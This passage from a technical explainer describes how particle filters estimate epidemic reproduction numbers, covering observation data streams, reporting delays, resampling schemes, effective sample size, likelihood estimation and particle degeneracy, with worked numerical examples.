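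The wastewater results depend on the assumption that shedding per infection stayed constant. If people infected in July shed less virus than those infected in March, perhaps because more of them had some immunity, the second wave was larger than estimated. Watson and colleagues also chose a prior that kept the reported share smooth, which affects how the filter divides a sudden change between reporting and transmission.

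The researchers also could not determine what share of infections was reported. Three plausible values for shedding gave shares of 42%, 61% and 80% on 1 April 2022, although the relative changes over time were similar. To narrow the range, they used infections among about 20,000 border workers who were tested weekly. They also noted that around 40% of people aged 20 to 25 had reported a case within six months, so the overall share was unlikely to be below 40%.

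Wastewater data work less well for small populations. *Wastewater-based reproduction numbers and projections of COVID-19 cases in three areas*, a study of Japanese data from 2021 and 2022, found the noisiest trends in the area with the smallest population. Rain also causes errors, and heavy rainfall in Wellington produced two extreme values in the New Zealand data.

### Surveys and how many people to sample

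Regularly testing a representative sample is the most direct way to measure infection. Watson and colleagues call such surveys the gold standard, but largely because of their cost, no country except the United Kingdom ran them regularly at national level during the pandemic. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a particle filter to decide how large each survey round should be.

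Before each survey round, the filter forecasts the epidemic and simulates possible results for different sample sizes. It then recommends the smallest sample likely to give an interval no wider than a chosen target. The recommended sample is larger when the epidemic is hard to predict than when earlier data already constrain the forecast.

A test of the method drew on more than a million samples from Canadian blood donors, which laboratories had already checked for coronavirus antibodies. For each week, the test used only as many of these samples as the method recommended. The target was a 90% interval no more than 10 percentage points wide for the share of people with antibodies from infection. Counting each region's weeks separately, the method met this target in 94% of the weeks that had samples. The recommended sample sizes were largest during the Omicron wave.

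That success rate concerns the width of the intervals, not whether they contained the true values. The width also depends on how Manathunga and colleagues tuned the filter. To prevent a few particles from getting nearly all the weight, they raised each week's likelihood (the probability of the data under a given particle) to the power 0.2, which in effect counted five blood samples as one.

A more serious weakness appeared in a simulation where Manathunga and colleagues raised the transmission rate by 55% without giving the filter any advance information. For about the next five rounds, while the filter was still adjusting to the new rate, it predicted a 96% chance of meeting the target width but met it only 89% of the time. A method that samples less when the model's uncertainty is low will collect the least data just before an unexpected change. The researchers recognise that their rule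 doesn't include the value of data as a check on the model, and they recommend a minimum sample size. That minimum seems essential for any system meant to detect new variants.

### Combining several data streams

The filter can use several kinds of data at once by calculating a likelihood for each and multiplying the likelihoods. If today's case count is seven times as probable under one particle as under another, and today's hospital admissions are three times as probable, the first particle receives 21 times the weight.

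Multiplying the streams' likelihoods is correct only if the streams are independent given the hidden state. Cases and admissions can rise and fall together because both follow infections, but once the number of infections is known, an unusually high case count must not make an unusually high admission count more likely. A public holiday that delays both kinds of report would violate this assumption.

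*EpiFusion* (Judge, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a likelihood for case counts by one for a family tree of virus genomes. The tree contains information about spread before the first reported case and is less sensitive to changes in case reporting. The method assumes the two sources are independent, although a patient whose virus is sequenced may also appear in the case count. An earlier method, EpiInf, avoids this assumption by treating cases as unsequenced events on the same tree, but the calculation becomes impractical as the numbers grow.

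The Saskatoon filter multiplies eight likelihoods, for new cases, cumulative cases, cumulative admissions to intensive care and to other wards, the number of patients in each, cumulative deaths and wastewater. These data streams are not independent. Cumulative cases are the sum of daily cases, so a single unusual day affects the daily comparison once and the cumulative comparison on every day that follows. Li and colleagues also use hospital admissions twice, as an input to the model and as data to compare it with.

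Double counting makes the filter too confident. If the same count enters twice, a likelihood ratio of 7 between two particles becomes 49 with no new evidence. Li and colleagues chose a low dispersion value, k = 5, which partly compensates by weakening each comparison, but the two errors need not cancel exactly. A safer design would use only the daily figures and estimate the noise in each stream separately.

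When a data stream is missing, the filter sets its likelihood to 1 for every particle, so it has no effect on the weights. On days without wastewater samples, for example, Watson and colleagues' filter uses case counts alone. If no data arrive, Steyn and colleagues also skip resampling, because all the particles remain equally likely. The software must distinguish a missing count from a count of zero, because a zero would be strong evidence against any particle with many infections.

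On a day with no case count, a likelihood of 1 is correct if the count is missing for a reason unrelated to the epidemic, such as a laboratory never testing on Tuesdays. But if a laboratory stops reporting because it has too many samples, the missing count is evidence that infections are high. The observation model must then include the probability that a count is missing.

### Incomplete counts and later revisions

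The most recent figures are often incomplete. In New Zealand, daily counts of COVID-19 admissions changed as hospitals sent in their records, and Plank and colleagues found that the latest one to two weeks were typically incomplete. If only 60% of yesterday's admissions have been reported, a filter that treats the count as final will estimate a sharp fall that didn't happen.

Whether a recent day's count is complete depends on how the agency assigns cases to days. If it counts cases by the day the report arrived, yesterday's count is complete today, apart from corrections. If it counts them by the day people fell ill, yesterday's count will keep growing, because many of those people have not yet taken a test. Counts by date of illness follow transmission more closely, but the forecaster has to allow for cases not yet reported.

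One way to handle late reports is to leave out the days that are still incomplete. Plank and colleagues used only data at least 21 days old to estimate the share of cases that lead to hospital admission. This approach is robust but slow to detect a change in severity. Another way is to adjust the observation model. If past experience suggests that 60% of admissions are on record after one day, the filter multiplies each particle's expected count for that day by 0.6. This keeps the newest information, but it fails if hospitals suddenly report faster or slower than before.

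Revisions also matter when testing a filter, because the final, corrected figures include information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. Plank and colleagues avoided this problem by generating each forecast from the data supplied on the date of that forecast.

For most national forecasts, restarting from saved particles is a simple and sufficient way to account for revised counts. If revisions reach back up to 14 days, the program keeps the particles from each of the last 15 days. Every morning it loads the oldest set, whose data are final, and repeats the last 14 daily updates with the corrected counts. It replaces the saved sets with the new ones so that the next day's starting point reflects the corrections. This takes 14 times as much computation as a single update, but the daily computation doesn't grow as the epidemic continues.

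*Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements* (Rosato, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) makes going back to earlier days part of the filter. Its SEIR model, in which immunity wears off, has two regimes, normal spread and outbreak, and the transmission rate doubles during an outbreak. Each day, the filter takes every particle back a fixed number of days, simulates a new path to the present and compares it with all the data now available for that period, including late arrivals. The new weight divides out the contribution of the old path, so no count is used twice. Older methods for late data change only the weights, so they cannot correct a path that went wrong several days ago.

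One test of the filter used simulated epidemics in a population of 10,000, with one count every day and a second count every third day, which arrived three days late. With one outbreak, the mean squared error of the estimated outbreak probability was 0.049 for a standard filter, 0.027 with a three-day window and 0.011 with a seven-day window. With two outbreaks, the standard filter again had the largest error and the seven-day window the smallest.

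The comparison exaggerates the benefit of simulating new paths, because some of the improvement must come from having more data. The standard filter discarded all the late counts, while the three-day window used 242 of them. By Rosato and colleagues' tally, the seven-day window used another 241. The test also left out a restart from saved particles, which would have used the same late counts, and it included no real surveillance data. A longer window has a drawback too, since a single random path must match more days of data at once.

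## One daily update, step by step

A forecaster who has a rule for how transmission changes and an observation model can run the daily update. The prediction step moves yesterday's estimate forward one day, and the correction step adjusts the result using today's count.

### The filtering recursion

Yesterday's estimate is a probability distribution over the hidden state x_{t−1}, given the counts y_1 to y_{t−1}. The prediction for today is

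P(x_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) = Σ P(x_t | x_{t−1}) × P(x_{t−1} | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where the sum runs over every state the epidemic could have been in yesterday. For continuous quantities such as β_t, an integral replaces the sum. When today's count arrives, Bayes' rule, now written with its denominator, gives the corrected distribution:

P(x_t | y_1, …, y_t) = P(y_t | x_t) × P(x_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

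The denominator is the probability the model gave to today's count before anyone saw it. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Tomorrow's prediction then starts from the corrected distribution.

These two steps have exact solutions only in special cases, as Fearnhead and Künsch explain in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017). The earlier SEIR example has about 36 billion ways to divide its 6,000 simulated people among the four compartments, and an exact calculation would have to sum over all of them for every possible β_t. If R_t is the only hidden quantity, a grid of R_t values is enough, which is how the existing method EpiFilter estimates R_t. In larger models, the particle filter replaces the sum with simulation and represents the whole distribution with a few thousand particles.

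### The bootstrap filter

The program first draws N particles from a distribution of plausible starting states. Every day after that, it carries out five steps:

1. Simulate. Change each particle's transmission parameter by a random amount and run its epidemic forward by one day.
2. Weight. Use the observation model to calculate w_i, the probability of today's count given particle i.
3. Normalise. Divide each w_i by the total of all N, which gives weights W_i that add up to one.
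4. Record. Calculate the day's estimates, such as the mean R_t, from the weighted particles, and store the average of the w_i.
5. Resample. Draw N particles from the current set so that particle i receives N × W_i copies on average, and give every copy the same weight.

The first step is the prediction, and the second and third apply Bayes' rule. Fearnhead and Künsch place resampling at the start of the next day, which gives the same algorithm.

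A copy must include everything the particle contains. In a renewal model with hidden infections, this means its recent infection history as well as its R_t. Otherwise, a particle could combine a high R_t from one simulation with infections from another where R_t was low. Steyn and colleagues copy the history further back than both the longest interval between linked cases and the longest reporting delay.

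The recursion contains P(x_t | x_{t−1}), the probability of moving from one epidemic state to another, but the five steps never calculate it. A general particle filter can draw new states from any suitable distribution q, and it corrects for that choice in the weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(y_t | x_t) × P(x_t | x_{t−1}) / q(x_t)

The bootstrap filter draws from the epidemic model, so q(x_t) equals P(x_t | x_{t−1}) and the two cancel. The forecaster therefore needs a program that can simulate the epidemic, but not a formula for the probability of each simulated change. That formula is simple enough for one day of the SEIR model, with three binomial probabilities and a normal density for the change in log β_t, but it may be impossible to write down for a model that follows individuals through homes and workplaces. The forecaster still needs a formula for the observation model, which is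 usually much simpler.

This makes it easy to change the epidemic model. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, ran the same bootstrap filter on an SEIR model and a discrete-time Hawkes process. In a Hawkes process, which is closely related to the renewal model, past cases raise the expected number of new ones. The two versions needed different simulation code but weighted and resampled particles in the same way.

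The particles move without regard to today's count, so if the count is surprising, most of them will fit it poorly and receive very little weight. More elaborate filters use the count to guide the simulation. Steyn and colleagues found this unnecessary for their New Zealand models, although they describe the simpler approach as suboptimal.

### One day by hand

Suppose that the weighted sum of recent cases in a renewal model is 100, so that a particle with reproduction number R expects 100R cases today. After their random steps, five particles have R values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The agency reports 112 cases, and the observation model is a Poisson distribution. For the particle with an R of 1.1, the probability of the count is

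w = e^(−110) × 110^112 / 112! ≈ 0.037

The same formula gives the other weights:

| R | Expected cases | Probability of 112 cases (w) | Normalised weight (W) | Expected copies (5W) | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.0031 | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0.0188 | 0.272 | 1.36 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 0.0370 | 0.534 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 130 | 0.0102 | 0.147 | 0.74 | 1 |

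After the count arrives, the weighted mean of R rises from 1.02 to about 1.09, and the standard deviation falls from 0.17 to 0.10. The mean has moved most of the way to 1.12, the value of R estimated from the count alone. The effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 2.6, so the five unequally weighted particles carry roughly as much information as two or three equally weighted ones.

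The last column comes from systematic resampling. The program lays the weights end to end along a line from 0 to 1. The first particle covers 0 to 0.002, the second continues to 0.047, the third to 0.319, the fourth to 0.853 and the fifth to 1. The program then picks a random point between 0 and 0.2 and adds four more points at intervals of 0.2. If the first point is 0.1, the points at 0.1 and 0.3 fall on the third particle, those at 0.5 and 0.7 on the fourth, and the one at 0.9 on the fifth. The five particles therefore receive 0, 0, 2, 2 and 1 copies.

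The new set has R values of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.10. The difference from the weighted mean of 1.09 is due to chance. With a first point of 0.03, the copies would have been 0, 1, 1, 3 and 0, and the mean would have been 1.04. The program should therefore calculate the day's estimates before it resamples.

The two copies of each duplicated particle are identical until the next day's random steps separate them. With a step size σ of 0.05, the five changes might be +0.03, −0.06, +0.02, −0.05 and +0.01, which gives R values of 1.03, 0.94, 1.12, 1.05 and 1.31. If the weighted sum of recent cases has risen to 105, the particles' predictions are now about 108, 99, 118, 110 and 138 cases. If the agency reports 116 cases, the weights are 0.25, 0.08, 0.33, 0.29 and 0.06, and the mean R is about 1.07.

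The two particles that both started the day at 1.0 now have weights of 0.25 and 0.08, so the next resampling will probably make more copies of the one that moved up. In a stochastic SEIR model, copies also separate because each draws its own numbers of infections and recoveries. If the flows between compartments have no randomness, only the steps in β_t separate the copies. If β_t were also constant, the copies would stay identical.

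Five particles are far too few for real use. Here, no particle has an R between 1.1 and 1.3 on the first day, so the filter assigns no probability to an R of 1.2.

### Four ways to choose the copies

In the example, the particle with an R of 1.1 should receive 2.67 copies, but a particle can only be copied a whole number of times. Every standard resampling scheme gives the right number on average, but some add much more randomness than others. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (Douc, Cappé and Moulines, 2005) describes the four main schemes.

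Multinomial resampling makes N independent draws, choosing each particle with probability equal to its weight. Residual resampling first copies each particle as many times as the whole-number part of N times its weight, which in the example gives one copy of the third particle and two of the fourth. It then fills the remaining two places at random, with probabilities proportional to the leftover fractions.

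Stratified resampling divides the line from 0 to 1 into N equal segments and picks an independent random point in each. Systematic resampling also uses one point per segment, but puts it at the same position in every segment, so it needs only one random number.

For the worked example, the randomness can be calculated exactly:

| Scheme | Possible copies of the R = 1.1 particle | Standard deviation of that number | Standard deviation of the mean R after resampling |
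|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0 to 5 | 1.12 | 0.046 |
| Residual | 2 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.040 |
| Stratified | 2 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.022 |
| Systematic | 2 or 3 | 0.47 | 0.032 |

Multinomial resampling performs worst in both respects, and about 2% of the time it loses the best particle. Systematic resampling always rounds the expected number of copies up or down to a whole number, so it adds the least randomness to the copies of this particle. But it doesn't give the most accurate mean, because the particles happen to be in order of R and a low starting point picks the lower of two neighbouring particles in several segments at once. In stratified resampling, the choices in different segments are independent, so their errors partly cancel.

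Douc and colleagues prove that residual and stratified resampling never have a larger variance than multinomial resampling, whatever the weights. They also state that both schemes keep the number of copies within one of its expected value, but the table shows 4 copies where the expected value is 2.67. Gerber, Chopin and Whiteley (2017), in *Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods*, give the correct limit for stratified resampling, a difference of at most two.

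Systematic resampling has no such guarantee, and Douc and colleagues construct a case where it fails badly. In an epidemic version, 1,000 particles are stored in an order that alternates between R values of 0.9 and 1.2, and the particles at 1.2 hold 75% of the total weight. Each particle at 1.2 should receive 1.5 copies and each particle at 0.9 should receive 0.5. Because the pattern repeats and the method uses a single starting point, every pair is rounded the same way. After resampling, either all the particles have an R of 1.2 or only half of them do, and adding more particles doesn't help. With multinomial resampling, the share of particles at 1.2 would average 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

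Such a regular pattern is unlikely in practice, and shuffling the particles before resampling removes the problem. Gerber and colleagues offer another solution, the Srinivasan sampling process (SSP), which takes two particles at a time and moves a fraction of a copy from one to the other until one of them has a whole number of copies. For example, it changes expected copies of 1.36 and 2.67 to 2 and 2.03 with 34% probability, or to 1.03 and 3 with 66% probability. These probabilities keep each particle's average number of copies unchanged. Like systematic resampling, SSP only rounds each expected number of copies up or down, but Gerber and colleagues prove that its error vanishes as the number of particles grows, whatever their order.

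Sorting the particles before stratified resampling can also reduce the variance that resampling adds. If R_t is the only hidden quantity, sorting by R_t makes this variance shrink in proportion to 1/N² instead of 1/N. Gerber and colleagues extend the result to d hidden quantities, where the rate is roughly 1/N^(1 + 1/d). An SEIR particle in a closed population has four independent quantities, so the improvement is much smaller and may not be worth the programming effort.

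According to *On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* (Chopin, Singh and colleagues, 2022), the choice of resampling scheme matters most when the weights are nearly equal. This is common in epidemics because noisy counts do little to distinguish between particles. When all weights are equal, there is no reason to discard any particle. Systematic and stratified resampling then keep each one exactly once, while multinomial resampling loses about 37% of them by chance. In the paper's experiments, the best results came from SSP resampling and from systematic resampling with the particles partially ordered so that those of below-average weight come first.

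Forecasters use different resampling schemes. Temfack and Wyse use stratified resampling, while *Particle Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2025) prefers systematic resampling because its estimates vary less in practice. Steyn and colleagues use multinomial resampling, but with enough particles (100,000) to keep the extra noise small. Stratified resampling seems the safest default, since it is almost as simple as systematic resampling and is supported by a proof.

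### When to resample

Resampling always makes today's estimate slightly worse, because it replaces exact weights with random whole numbers of copies and adds no new information. The benefit comes on later days.

Without resampling, each particle's weight is the product of its fit on every day so far, so small differences in fit compound quickly. Suppose the five particles from the example kept their R values for a week, and every day brought the same count and the same weighted sum. The particle with an R of 1.1 would hold 99% of the weight. The program would still spend four fifths of its time on the other four, which would contribute almost nothing. Resampling moves that effort to R values that fit better, and the random steps then spread the copies over nearby values.

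This benefit depends on how far apart the copies can move. Fearnhead and Künsch point out that a model with large random changes quickly regains the variety lost in resampling. When the changes are small, the copies stay close together, and frequent resampling can leave many near-identical particles.

Many programs therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. Temfack and Wyse mention half the number of particles as a common choice, although they apply it to a separate set of parameter values and resample the simulated epidemics every day. In the worked example, the effective sample size of 2.6 is just above half of the five particles, so a program with this rule would not resample. It would keep the five particles with their unequal weights, simulate the next day, and multiply each weight by the probability of the new count.

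Skipping unnecessary resampling also saves time when the simulations run on separate processors. Resampling needs all the weights at once, so every processor has to wait for the slowest, a limitation that *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) mentions. This hardly matters for a single national series, and resampling daily with the stratified scheme is easier to program. A threshold for resampling is more useful when the counts are noisy, because the weights may then stay nearly equal for days.

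The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, when all weights are equal. The program must calculate it before resampling, because resampling makes all weights equal. In the example, the formula would then give 5 even though only three different R values remain.

People often interpret the effective sample size as the number of independent draws from the correct distribution that would give equally precise estimates. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) shows that the usual formula only loosely approximates that number, because it relies on assumptions that fail even in simple examples. The formula is good enough for deciding when to resample, but too rough for calculating error bars.

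A high effective sample size also doesn't mean the filter is accurate, as *Learning to Bias* (2026) points out. Suppose the five R values had been 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. All five particles would predict about 80 cases, far below the count of 112. Because they would be almost equally wrong, their weights would be fairly similar, and the effective sample size would be 3.9, higher than in the original example. The average weight before normalisation would show the problem, because it would be about 0.00015 instead of 0.014.

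### The probability of the data

That average has a precise meaning. Before the count arrives, each of the N particles is equally likely, and particle i gives the count a probability of w_i. The overall probability of the count is therefore approximately

P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ≈ (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N) / N

The average likelihood across the particles is the denominator in Bayes' rule. In the worked example it is 0.0693 / 5, or about 0.014, so the model gave a count of exactly 112 a probability of 1.4%. Any single count gets a low probability when the plausible range is this wide, and even a Poisson forecast with a mean of exactly 112 would give that count only 3.8%. If the program skipped resampling the day before, the particles have unequal weights, so it must weight the average by yesterday's normalised weights.

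Multiplying the daily average weights together estimates the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole series of counts under the model. On the second day of the example, the average weight was about 0.022, so the likelihood of the two counts is about 0.014 × 0.022, or 0.0003. A forecaster can compare the likelihoods for different values of a fixed parameter to see which value explains the data better.

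The numbers soon become too small for a computer. At a typical probability of 0.02 a day, the product falls below the smallest number that standard arithmetic can store after about 190 days, and the program would treat it as zero. Programs therefore add up logarithms:

log-likelihood ≈ log(average weight on day 1) + log(average weight on day 2) + …

Steyn and colleagues print this formula with an extra division by the number of days, although their own derivation leads to the plain sum. The extra division matters to anyone who copies the formula into software. If the log-likelihoods of two parameter values differ by 10 over 100 days, the data are about 22,000 times more likely under one value than the other. Dividing by 100 would reduce that factor to only 1.1, and the data would hardly seem to favour either value.

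The likelihood estimate, which is the product of the daily average weights, varies from run to run because the filter uses random numbers. Its average over many runs is correct for any number of particles. Fearnhead and Künsch note that this is generally not true of a single day's average weight, although Temfack and Wyse describe the daily estimate as unbiased too. The daily estimate is unbiased on the first day, when the particles come straight from the starting distribution. On later days, the filter has selected the particles using weights divided by their random total, and this division introduces a small bias. The product is free of this bias because the same total appears in the previous day's average weight and cancels out.

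An unbiased likelihood estimate can still be misleading in a single run. *Probabilistic learning of nonlinear dynamical systems using sequential Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that in difficult cases, with too few particles, almost every run can give a likelihood below the true value, while rare runs with very high values bring the average up to it. Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate also introduces a downward bias. A forecaster who compares two models should therefore run each one several times and check that the difference between the models is larger than the differences between runs of the same model.

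### Computing cost and the number of particles

The computation needed for one update is proportional to the number of particles. With 10,000 particles, a day of the stochastic SEIR model takes 30,000 binomial draws for the flows between compartments, 10,000 normal draws for the changes in β_t, and 10,000 evaluations of the observation model. Stratified or systematic resampling adds one pass through the list of weights. The computation per update stays the same however long the epidemic has lasted.

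The random error of an estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many particles. Suppose the standard deviation of R among the particles is 0.10, as in the worked example, and the particles are independent and equally weighted. The mean R then has a standard error of 0.01 with 100 particles and 0.001 with 10,000. Unequal weights and repeated resampling make the real error larger.

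The ends of an interval are harder to estimate than the mean because few particles lie near them. If R has a normal distribution, each end of the 95% interval has a standard error about 2.7 times that of the mean. Estimating the ends as precisely as the mean would take about seven times as many particles. This is partly why a filter with a stable central estimate can still produce intervals that change noticeably between runs.

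Adding particles reduces the computing error but not the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Even with infinitely many particles, the standard deviation of R would settle at a fixed value above zero. In the example, the standard error of the mean is 0.001, which is already negligible beside the standard deviation of 0.10 for R. Going from 10,000 particles to a million would improve the estimate of the mean by too little to affect any public health decision.

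Errors also carry over from one day to the next, since today's particles come from yesterday's. Fearnhead and Künsch explain that the error need not build up if the filter's starting point gradually loses its influence. A transmission rate that changes every day helps, because an unlucky set of β_t values matters less as new steps and counts arrive. A filter that includes an unknown constant may need far more particles as the series grows longer, because the constant's values are not renewed in this way.

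Quasi-Monte Carlo filters replace independent random numbers with points that cover the range of possibilities more evenly, and their error can shrink faster, at a rate close to 1/N. Fearnhead and Künsch caution that models with many hidden quantities need a large N before this advantage appears. For most daily forecasts, it is easier to run an ordinary filter with more particles.

Steyn and colleagues found that 100,000 particles gave stable estimates and intervals for all their New Zealand models, while about 1,000 were enough to estimate the likelihood. Temfack and Wyse used 10,000 for their simulated SEIR epidemics. The right number depends on the model and how well it fits, because a count far from the model's predictions leaves only a few particles with substantial weight.

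Steyn and colleagues recommend running the filter several times on the same data and increasing N until the estimates stop changing noticeably. Repeated runs would not reveal a programming mistake, because it would affect every run in the same way, so they also suggest simulating an epidemic with known values and checking that the filter recovers them. If R_t is the only hidden quantity, a forecaster can also compare the results with those of EpiFilter, which uses no random draws.

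## Loss of variety among particles, and its remedies

A particle filter can only use the values its particles hold, and it can run short of useful values in two ways. The first is weight degeneracy, in which a new count puts almost all the weight on a few particles. The second is a loss of distinct histories. Each round of resampling permanently removes some particles, so after many rounds thousands of particles can descend from the same few ancestors, even if their current values differ and their weights are nearly equal.

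The effective sample size reveals weight degeneracy but not shared histories. The program can detect shared histories by giving each particle its own label on the first day, copying the labels along with the particles, and counting how many different labels survive.

The more uneven the weights, the faster resampling reduces the number of distinct ancestors. With multinomial resampling, the chance that two particles have the same parent is one divided by the effective sample size. If 10,000 particles have an effective sample size of 1,000 every day, a standard approximation from population genetics gives about 2 × 1,000 / n distinct ancestors n days back, or about 20 at 100 days. Today's estimate of R_t is barely affected, because the random steps since then have spread the particles out again. But an estimate of when R_t peaked three months ago would depend on about 20 histories, and the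 estimate of a fixed parameter is affected even more because the parameter takes no random steps.

### Why weights concentrate

If the logarithms of the weights roughly follow a normal distribution with variance s², then

effective sample size ≈ N × e^(−s²)

The formula comes from dividing the square of the average weight by the average squared weight. The effective number of particles falls quickly as s² grows. With N = 100,000, it is about 37,000 when s² is 1, about 1,800 when s² is 4, and about 12 when s² is 9. When s² is 9, a particle whose log weight is one standard deviation above average has 20 times the weight of a particle with an average log weight.

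In a single run with s² = 9, the program would usually report an effective sample size above 100. The formula's average includes very rare particles with very large weights, and a set of 100,000 usually contains none of them. The reported figure is too high because the filter has missed part of the distribution it should represent.

Extra regions or age groups make this worse because a particle has to match all of them at once. Suppose each region has its own transmission rate, and its count independently adds 1 to the variance of the log weights. Keeping 1,000 effective particles then takes about 2,700 particles for one region and 8.1 million for nine. Fearnhead and Künsch describe the general result that the largest weight approaches one as the number of observed quantities grows, unless the number of particles grows exponentially. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) found this collapse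 for a wide variety of models.

Loss of variety depends less on the number of quantities in the model than on how much information the data carry about them. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) relates the required number of particles to a variance that plays the same role as s², and *A Stable Particle Filter in High-Dimensions* (2014) notes that a filter can work even with infinitely many hidden quantities if the data carry little information. Extra data streams are therefore less harmful when they all measure the same thing. Nine equally precise streams that inform a single R_t narrow its range by at most a factor of three compared with one stream. If they agree with the particles' predictions, the effective sample size falls by no more than about a factor of three.

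A forecaster with many regions can update each region mainly on its own counts. This introduces a bias that is hard to quantify, because infections in one region also carry information about its neighbours.

### A sudden fall in transmission

Suppose that a lockdown cuts R_t from 1.5 to 0.8 overnight, while the filter models R_t as a random walk whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 0.025. The fall is 28 standard deviations, and the chance of a normally distributed step that large is about 1 in 10^172. The particles already differ a little beforehand, but none will be anywhere near 0.8.

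The simplified renewal example used earlier to compare step sizes shows what happens next, with 90 infections a day before the fall in one version and 9,000 in the other. The weighted sum of recent infections stays fixed. The exact estimates come from the Kalman filter, and the last column follows the lowest of 100,000 particles each day:

| Days since the fall | Exact estimate of R_t, 90 infections a day | Exact estimate, 9,000 a day | Approximate particle estimate, 9,000 a day |
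|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.96 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the small outbreak, the estimate stays above 1 for a week after the true value has dropped to 0.8. The 95% interval always extends about 0.12 either side of the estimate, because in this model its width depends on σ and the noise but not on how badly the counts fit. It doesn't include 0.8 until the twelfth day. A particle filter would reproduce this slow response fairly accurately, since about 12% of the particles still carry meaningful weight after the first surprising day. The error comes from the assumption that R_t changes slowly, so more particles would not reduce it.

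In the large outbreak, the counts are precise enough to outweigh that assumption, and the exact estimate falls to 0.96 in one day. The particle filter's estimate cannot fall that far because its lowest particle is at about 1.37. That particle receives practically all the weight, so every particle starts the next day as a copy of it, and the largest downward step among 100,000 is only about 0.11. The filter therefore needs six days to get close to 0.8. For most of that time, its interval after each update has almost no width, so a forecaster would see a precise estimate of R_t that is badly wrong.

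More observation noise prevents this collapse but makes the filter slow to respond again. With 9,000 expected cases and a dispersion of k = 100, the standard deviation of a count is about 905 instead of 95. The filter then behaves almost exactly as it does in the small outbreak.

### Resampling less often and copying shorter histories

Resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold slows the loss of histories, because fewer rounds of copying eliminate fewer ancestors, but it keeps some particles with little weight. It does not help when the transmission rate changes abruptly, because the effective sample size then falls below any sensible threshold on the first day.

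Fixed-lag resampling also protects older estimates. When the program resamples, it copies only the last L days of each particle's history and leaves earlier days as they were. The particles for 1 March stop changing L days later, so further resampling cannot reduce them to a handful of distinct values. Steyn and colleagues recommend this for renewal models and say it also makes the estimates less sensitive to the starting distribution.

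The drawback is that data arriving more than L days after a given date can no longer improve the estimate for that date. Values from before and after the cut may also come from different simulations, so only the last L days of a particle form a coherent history. This matters for questions that span several weeks. To estimate the date of New Zealand's first peak in R_t, Steyn and colleagues set L to 30 and stopped the filter on 5 April 2020, which gave them coherent histories back to 7 March. A larger L would make the coherent histories longer, but fewer of them would be distinct at the start of the period.

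### Small random shifts after resampling

Regularisation gives each particle a small random shift after resampling, so that copies no longer have identical values. Australia's COVID-19 forecasts used it in early 2020, as Price, Shearer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic*. Each particle carried a path for the reproduction number that another method had estimated, and the filter estimated the start date of the epidemic and the mean incubation and infectious periods. The epidemic equations had no randomness, so without the shifts, copies of a particle would have stayed identical for the rest of the run.

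For a single quantity and N particles, a common rule sets the standard deviation of the shifts to 1.06 × N^(−1/5) times that of the particles. With 10,000 particles, this is 17%, so each round of shifts increases the variance by about 3%. After 25 rounds without informative data, the variance would have doubled. The shifts can also create impossible states, such as a compartment with a negative number of people, which the program has to correct.

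Regularisation adds little when R_t already follows a random walk. If the particles' standard deviation is 0.06 and the random walk's daily step σ is 0.025, the shifts raise the effective daily step to only 0.027. Regularisation also does not restore variety after a complete collapse, because the size of the shifts depends on the spread of the weighted particles, which is then close to zero.

Extra observation noise has a related effect. In *Gaussian approximations for fast Bayesian inference of partially observed branching processes*, Lewis, Parrella and colleagues (2025) simulated epidemics without added noise in the counts but assumed some when fitting the model, because this made their particle filters work better. They describe the noise as a form of regularisation that also guards against errors in the model but makes the parameter estimates somewhat less accurate.

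### Looking ahead to today's count

An auxiliary particle filter uses the new count before it moves the particles. For each particle, it first makes a rough prediction of today's state and calculates g, the probability of the count under that prediction. It then resamples in proportion to the old weight multiplied by g, simulates the chosen particles properly, and gives each one a new weight:

new weight ∝ P(y_t | x_t) / g

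Dividing by g keeps the filter from using the count twice. The filter spends less computation on particles that are likely to fit badly, which is why *Sequential Monte Carlo Filtering Estimation of Ebola Progression in West Africa* (2016) combines this method with the bootstrap filter.

The main drawback is that every particle needs a second calculation. In *Can a latent Hawkes process be used for epidemiological modelling?* (2022), the rough prediction is a random simulation, so an unlucky run may lead the filter to discard a good particle. *Age-stratified epidemic model using a latent marked Hawkes process* (2022) extends the same filter to several age groups.

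Looking ahead helps little with the abrupt change. In the large outbreak, the filter would select the lowest of yesterday's particles, at about 1.44, and take ordinary random steps from there. The best would reach about 1.33 on the first day, compared with 1.37 for the bootstrap filter.

A more effective method uses the count when drawing the step itself. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) explains that this reduces weight collapse because the particles move towards values that fit the new data. In the same example, the step would take the particles to about 0.98 on the first day, close to the exact 0.96. But this method loses the bootstrap filter's advantage of needing only a simulator. In practice, reporting delays weaken both methods. If cases appear about six days after infection, today's count provides very little information about today's step in R_t, and the filter would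 have to revise the steps of the previous week.

### Splitting an update into stages

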